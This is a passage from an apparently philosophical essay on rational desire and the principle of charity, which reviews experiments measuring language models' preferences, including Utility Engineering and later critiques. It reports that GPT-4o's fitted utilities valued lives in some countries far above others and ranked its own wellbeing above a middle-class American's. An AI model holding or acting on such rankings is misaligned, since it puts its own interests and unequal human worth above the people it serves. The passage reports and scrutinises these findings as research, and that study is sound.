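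The methods that Chalmers reviewed in early 2025 worked better for beliefs than for goals. In one experiment, researchers trained a network to play the board game Othello, then trained a second program, called a probe, to read the positions of the pieces from the network's internal activity. When they altered this activity to represent a white piece in place of a black one, the network made moves that suited the altered board. This is good evidence that the network had something like a belief about the board. But the researchers could train the probe only because they knew where the pieces were. To train a probe for goals, they would already need to know the network's goals. Some language models write out their reasoning, which may mention goals, but Chalmers notes that this text often misrepresents how they reached their answers.

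Even a method that finds only beliefs would help with Karl. Suppose we could establish from his brain that he expects the charity to deliver soup. That would rule out the bizarre interpretation, which explains his payments only by supposing that he expects mud, and we would not have to assume that soup is a better thing to want. We would still need another argument against the interpretation that Karl wants only to make the movements involved in paying.

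Chalmers thinks AI systems may have a psychology quite unlike ours, but he expects them to act, at least roughly, in ways they believe will bring about what they desire. He suggests that acting this way is part of what it is to have beliefs and desires. Some philosophers deny that AI systems have minds, and so deny that they have desires. Chalmers thinks researchers can avoid that dispute by using a broader notion of a goal, in which even a thermostat can aim for 70 degrees.

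### Whether charity limits what an agent can want

On the strictest view of charity, there are some desires that no agent can have. If wanting paperclips for their own sake is one of them, a paperclip maximizer is impossible, and we would need another description of any machine that looked like one.

Suppose a machine makes paperclips. It buys steel when steel is cheap, switches to recycled wire when the steel runs out, turns down money it can't spend on making paperclips, and carries on when nobody buys them. An interpreter could say that it really wants to feed the hungry and believes that making paperclips is the way to do it, but then she must also say that it learns nothing from any evidence to the contrary. The principle of charity applies to how an agent learns as well as what it values, so this interpretation is uncharitable too. She has to choose between ascribing a strange goal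 and ascribing ordinary goals with strange beliefs that no evidence can change. If a human behaved like this, we might reasonably suspect a delusion. But a machine need not share human values, so it is more plausible that it really wants paperclips.

So charity is better understood as a default that evidence can defeat. The more circumstances in which the machine finds a way to make paperclips, the harder it is to explain its behaviour by any other goal. Anscombe's man could likewise provide evidence against the default by going to a lot of trouble for mud when it would bring him nothing else.

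Even if the strict view were right, it would limit which desires we can ascribe, without setting a standard of rationality. People can violate a standard of rationality, but if nobody can want mud for its own sake, nobody can be irrational for wanting it. The strict view therefore wouldn't refute content neutrality, which is a claim about what coherence requires. But we would have to qualify the claim that a coherent agent can want anything, by restricting it to things an agent is able to want.

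Lewis complicates this by calling his principles about reasonable desires constraints of rationality, though Elliott notes that Lewis admitted to using "rationality" unusually broadly. In our terms, these principles concern substantive rationality, because they favour soup over mud. Lewis makes them part of what it is to have desires, but this doesn't add them to the axioms.

Our presumptions about what people want can affect whom we call incoherent. The preferences of Maurice the traveller and Herb the investor are coherent only if we describe their options more finely. We readily believe Maurice when he says that he would feel like a coward at home, but we would want much more evidence before believing that Herb hates buying Fiat shares when he could have bought Volkswagen. Until we have it, we will probably say that he is confused. Transitivity applies to both men in the same way, but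 because we presume that people want ordinary things, someone with strange desires is more likely to look incoherent when he isn't.

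## Language models tested for coherent preferences

Researchers can study a language model's preferences by asking it thousands of questions and checking whether the answers fit together. These experiments measure the coherence of the preferences separately from their content, which lets researchers test whether models that become more coherent also come to prefer particular things and, if so, whether coherence is the reason.

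*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known experiment of this kind. It concludes that language models have value systems and that these become more coherent as the models improve. Critics have questioned both claims, mostly over what the models' answers measure.

### Five hundred outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak", "Global poverty rates decline by 10%" and "You become a fry cook at McDonald's". They showed a model two of these at a time, labelled A and B, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to reply with one letter. Because a model's replies vary partly at random, they asked each question 20 times, ten times in each order, and recorded how often the model picked each outcome.

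The study covered 18 open models, from families such as Llama and Qwen, and five proprietary ones: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 2. Newer models have since superseded all of them.

Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs. The researchers asked about 8,965 of them, concentrating on pairs whose order was still in doubt, and fitted a Thurstonian model to the replies. In such a model the utility of an outcome x varies at random around an average μ(x), with variance σ²(x), and the chance of picking x over y is

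P(x ≻ y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If both variances are 1/2 and the averages differ by 1, the better outcome wins about 84 percent of the time. If the averages are equal, it is a coin toss. The researchers then used the fitted utilities to predict the model's replies about other pairs.

### Coherence and capability

For GPT-4o the predictions were right 92.0 percent of the time, against 50.3 percent for a program that answered at random. Circular preferences were rare too. If we settled three comparisons by tossing coins, two of the eight possible patterns would be circles, which is a quarter. In the largest models, Mazeika and colleagues put the rate below 1 percent. (The figure they give for GPT-4o works out at about 2.5 percent, if their logarithms are to base 10.)

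They measured capability by the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, and found these correlations with it across models:

| Measure | Correlation with exam score |
| --- | --- |
| Accuracy of the fitted utilities | 0.76 |
| Gap between a lottery's utility and the average utility of its prizes | −0.87 |
| Share of open-ended answers that pick the outcome with the highest utility | 0.87 |

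The second row is the closest the study comes to testing expected utility theory, since choices between certain outcomes can't reveal a violation of independence. More capable models valued a gamble, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, closer to the average of the values they gave its outcomes. This isn't quite a test of the axioms, because von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility scale comes from an agent's attitude to gambles, while the Thurstonian scale comes from how much its replies vary. A coherent agent that disliked risk could show a gap between the two scales without violating any axiom.

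Models that gave coherent replies about outcomes also did not discount future rewards in a way that keeps preferences stable over time. When researchers asked GPT-4o to choose between $1,000 now and another sum in one to 60 months, its choices closely followed a hyperbolic curve. Hyperbolic curves fitted the more capable models better than the less capable ones.

### Ten American lives for one Japanese life

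To compare the value of different people's lives, Mazeika and colleagues asked about various numbers of lives in each country and fitted a curve to the utilities:

U(N) = a · ln(N) + b.

If two countries have the same a, one life in the first is worth exp[(b₁ − b₂)/a] lives in the second. For GPT-4o, one life in Japan was worth roughly ten in the United States. Lives in Pakistan ranked above lives in China, which ranked above lives in the United States. GPT-4o's own wellbeing ranked above that of a middle-class American.

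These preferences are alarming, but none of them violates an axiom. If we swapped "Japan" and "the United States" in all of GPT-4o's replies, the replies would be exactly as coherent as before. The researchers also did not find that the models with the most coherent replies valued everyone equally. So far, the results are what we would expect if content neutrality is true.

It is less clear that GPT-4o would trade lives at this rate. The question described the options as "observations about the state of the world", and critics pointed out online that preferring one piece of news to another is different from being willing to give up one thing for the other. How welcome a piece of news is also depends on what one already believes. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that a model which believed cancer had already been cured might give the news of a cure a low utility. The fitted numbers therefore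 mix beliefs with desires, much as the interpretation of Karl's payments to the soup charity did. Mazeika also said in an online discussion that the exchange rates came much closer to one when models could reason before answering.

The ratios are also fragile because the formula turns differences in utility into multiples. If a is 0.5, a difference of 1.15 between the two values of b makes one life worth ten, on a scale where most utilities lie between −3 and 3. A small error in the curves can therefore change the exchange rate a lot while hardly affecting the order of the 500 outcomes.

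### Forced answers

When GPT-4o had no clear favourite, it tended to choose whichever outcome was labelled A, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to choose B. Critics took this as a sign that the models' preferences were weak or that something else was producing the replies.

Mazeika and colleagues answered that always picking the same letter is how a model expresses indifference when it has to choose. Given a choice between a car and $3,000, GPT-4o picked A in both orders. It consistently picked the money when they raised the sum to $10,000, and the car when they lowered it to $1,000. They also found that averaging over the two orders made the fitted utilities much more accurate.

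The example does show that GPT-4o was not ignoring the options. The improvement in accuracy is weaker evidence for indifference, since averaging would remove a bias towards the letter A whatever caused it. Even if GPT-4o had no preference between the car and $3,000, it may have been unable to compare them, like the person with the apple and the orange, rather than indifferent. Adding a few dollars to the $3,000 would help distinguish the two, since an indifferent agent would then prefer the money. The distinction matters because the researchers treat larger models' more decisive answers as evidence that their preferences are more complete, but an indifferent agent's preferences are complete too.

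*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested what happens when GPT-4o is allowed to state no preference. It used the same countries as the exchange rates and presented every pair in both directions, with three repetitions. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, GPT-4o again ranked lives in some countries above lives in others, but on a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, it chose the midpoint for every pair.

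This is a serious but not decisive problem for the claim that GPT-4o values lives unequally. A person who has learned that it is rude to rank nationalities would also choose the midpoint, whatever she felt. We could learn more by keeping the midpoint and varying the numbers. If one Japanese life is worth ten American ones to GPT-4o, it should prefer saving one person in Japan to saving five in the United States.

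*Mind the Gap* (2026) took a similar approach to moral dilemmas. The researchers let models answer "Equal" or "Depends" instead of picking one of two actions. They left these answers out when ranking a model's preferences and separately reported how often models gave them. A forced choice would have turned every such answer into a preference for one of the actions. Economists who equate preference with choice need not object to this, but they then have to say that the preference exists only when the model has no third option.

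*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) explains why it is easy to find a utility function in such replies. Before a model produces a letter, it gives each possible letter a score s, and it picks A over B with probability

e^s(A) / [e^s(A) + e^s(B)].

Economists have used the same formula since the 1970s to describe people choosing between options with different utilities. We can therefore read the scores for any single question as utilities, even if the model answers nonsensically, just as we could find a utility function for the robot that only twitches. To test for coherence, we have to check whether an option keeps its utility when we move it or change the other options. The models in this study sensibly required a higher return before accepting more risk. But their choices also depended on the position of the options and on which other options were available, and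 models that did badly on one of these tests tended to do badly on the other.

### Changing the task

Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini barely changed when they translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options or put pages of unrelated software code before the questions. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) varied the task instead. They asked models to choose while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and compared these choices with the ones the models made when asked directly. They collected over 1.2 million choices from Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

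In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits, such as "better vibes" and higher life expectancy. For each model and trait, the researchers compared the choices made under every pair of tasks, and the choices differed significantly in 37 percent of these comparisons. Claude Sonnet 4.6's choices varied most with the task, and the small Llama model's varied least, so greater capability did not make the answers more stable.

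In the other experiment, the models compared 50 outcomes. The broad order of the kinds of outcome stayed the same whenever the task changed, but the order within each kind often changed, and exchange rates shifted by a median factor of 2.47. Trhlik and colleagues conclude that a model has a family of stances, one for each context, rather than a single system of values.

These shifts need not be incoherent. A model that writes a video script may be predicting what the presenter would say, in which case its choice is evidence about the presenter. Or we could describe the outcomes more specifically, as we did for Maurice, and distinguish "a life saved, in a news article" from "a life saved, in a school essay". But a realist would then need a reason to think the model cares about the difference. Without one, it is more natural to conclude that at least some of the answers don't express what the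 model prefers.

### From answers to actions

A fitted utility function summarizes a model's answers to questions, and it could do this well even if the model didn't use it to decide what to do. Mazeika and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that models do use these utilities to make decisions.

First, the researchers asked open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire, and found that the largest models named the outcome with the highest utility more than 60 percent of the time. This shows that the ranking carries over to a different kind of question, although the model is still only answering questions about hypothetical choices. Second, they trained probes to predict an outcome's utility from the internal activity of three Llama models, and the probes predicted it well in the largest. That model's internal activity therefore contains information about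 utility, but so would the activity of a model that had only learned how people usually rate kayaks and asteroid impacts.

Some later studies therefore looked at tasks. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) compared the principles that models state in general terms with their choices in specific scenarios, which it called revealed preferences, but the models faced no consequences in either case. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested whether models do better at a task when success would bring about an outcome they rank highly, and found a gap between their rankings and their behaviour. It also describes 2026 work by Slama and colleagues, in which preferences predicted the models' advice about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed.

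*Value Leakage* (2026), however, reports that how long models persist at a task that leads to a donation depends on who will receive the money. The two findings are compatible, since a model may keep trying for longer without getting better at the task.

*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) tested 20 models from ten providers by having them carry out the tasks they chose. The models chose the short version of a task more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative. This is better evidence than a forced choice between A and B, because the choice determines what the model does next. But the results only concern preferences between kinds of work, so they don't show whether any model would act on a ranking of human lives.

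### Why models come to agree

More coherent models have more similar preferences, which we might not expect if coherence and content were unrelated. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of more capable models were more alike, and all 20 models in *AI Revealed Preferences* had similar preferences over questions and occupational tasks.

Some of this convergence may come from the measurement. Suppose two models have the same underlying ranking, but random error accounts for half the variation in each model's fitted utilities. The correlation between the two sets of utilities will be 0.5. If error falls to a tenth of the variation, the correlation rises to 0.9, although neither ranking has changed.

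Mazeika and colleagues suggest that any remaining convergence comes from the overlapping text on which developers train their models. They did not test this hypothesis by training models on different text, but it is much more plausible than an explanation from the axioms. The axioms permit every relabelling of a coherent ranking, so they can't explain why models settle on the same one. Models that learn more from human writing could become both more consistent and more alike. They could also pick up preferences from it that nobody intended to train.

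Developers may also be able to change what a model prefers. Someone later repeated the exchange-rate measurements on newer models and found only one, Grok 4 Fast, that valued people of different races and sexes about equally. They suspected that its developer had done this on purpose.

To change a model's preferences, Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to give the same answers as a simulated citizens' assembly. A larger model played the assembly's members, using profiles from US census data. On questions not seen in training, Llama's agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2 to 90.6 percent. The share of open-ended questions on which it picked the outcome with the highest utility fell from 36.6 to 30.0 percent. Training therefore changed its preferences a good deal but only slightly weakened the link between its utilities and its open-ended answers, which was never strong in so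 small a model.

The assembly's preferences were fairly ordinary, and similar ones appeared many times in the model's training text. A harder test would train a model on a ranking that almost nobody holds, such as one that swaps joy and misery, and then measure how coherent its answers were. If they were less coherent, the likely reason would be that the ranking was hard to learn from human writing.
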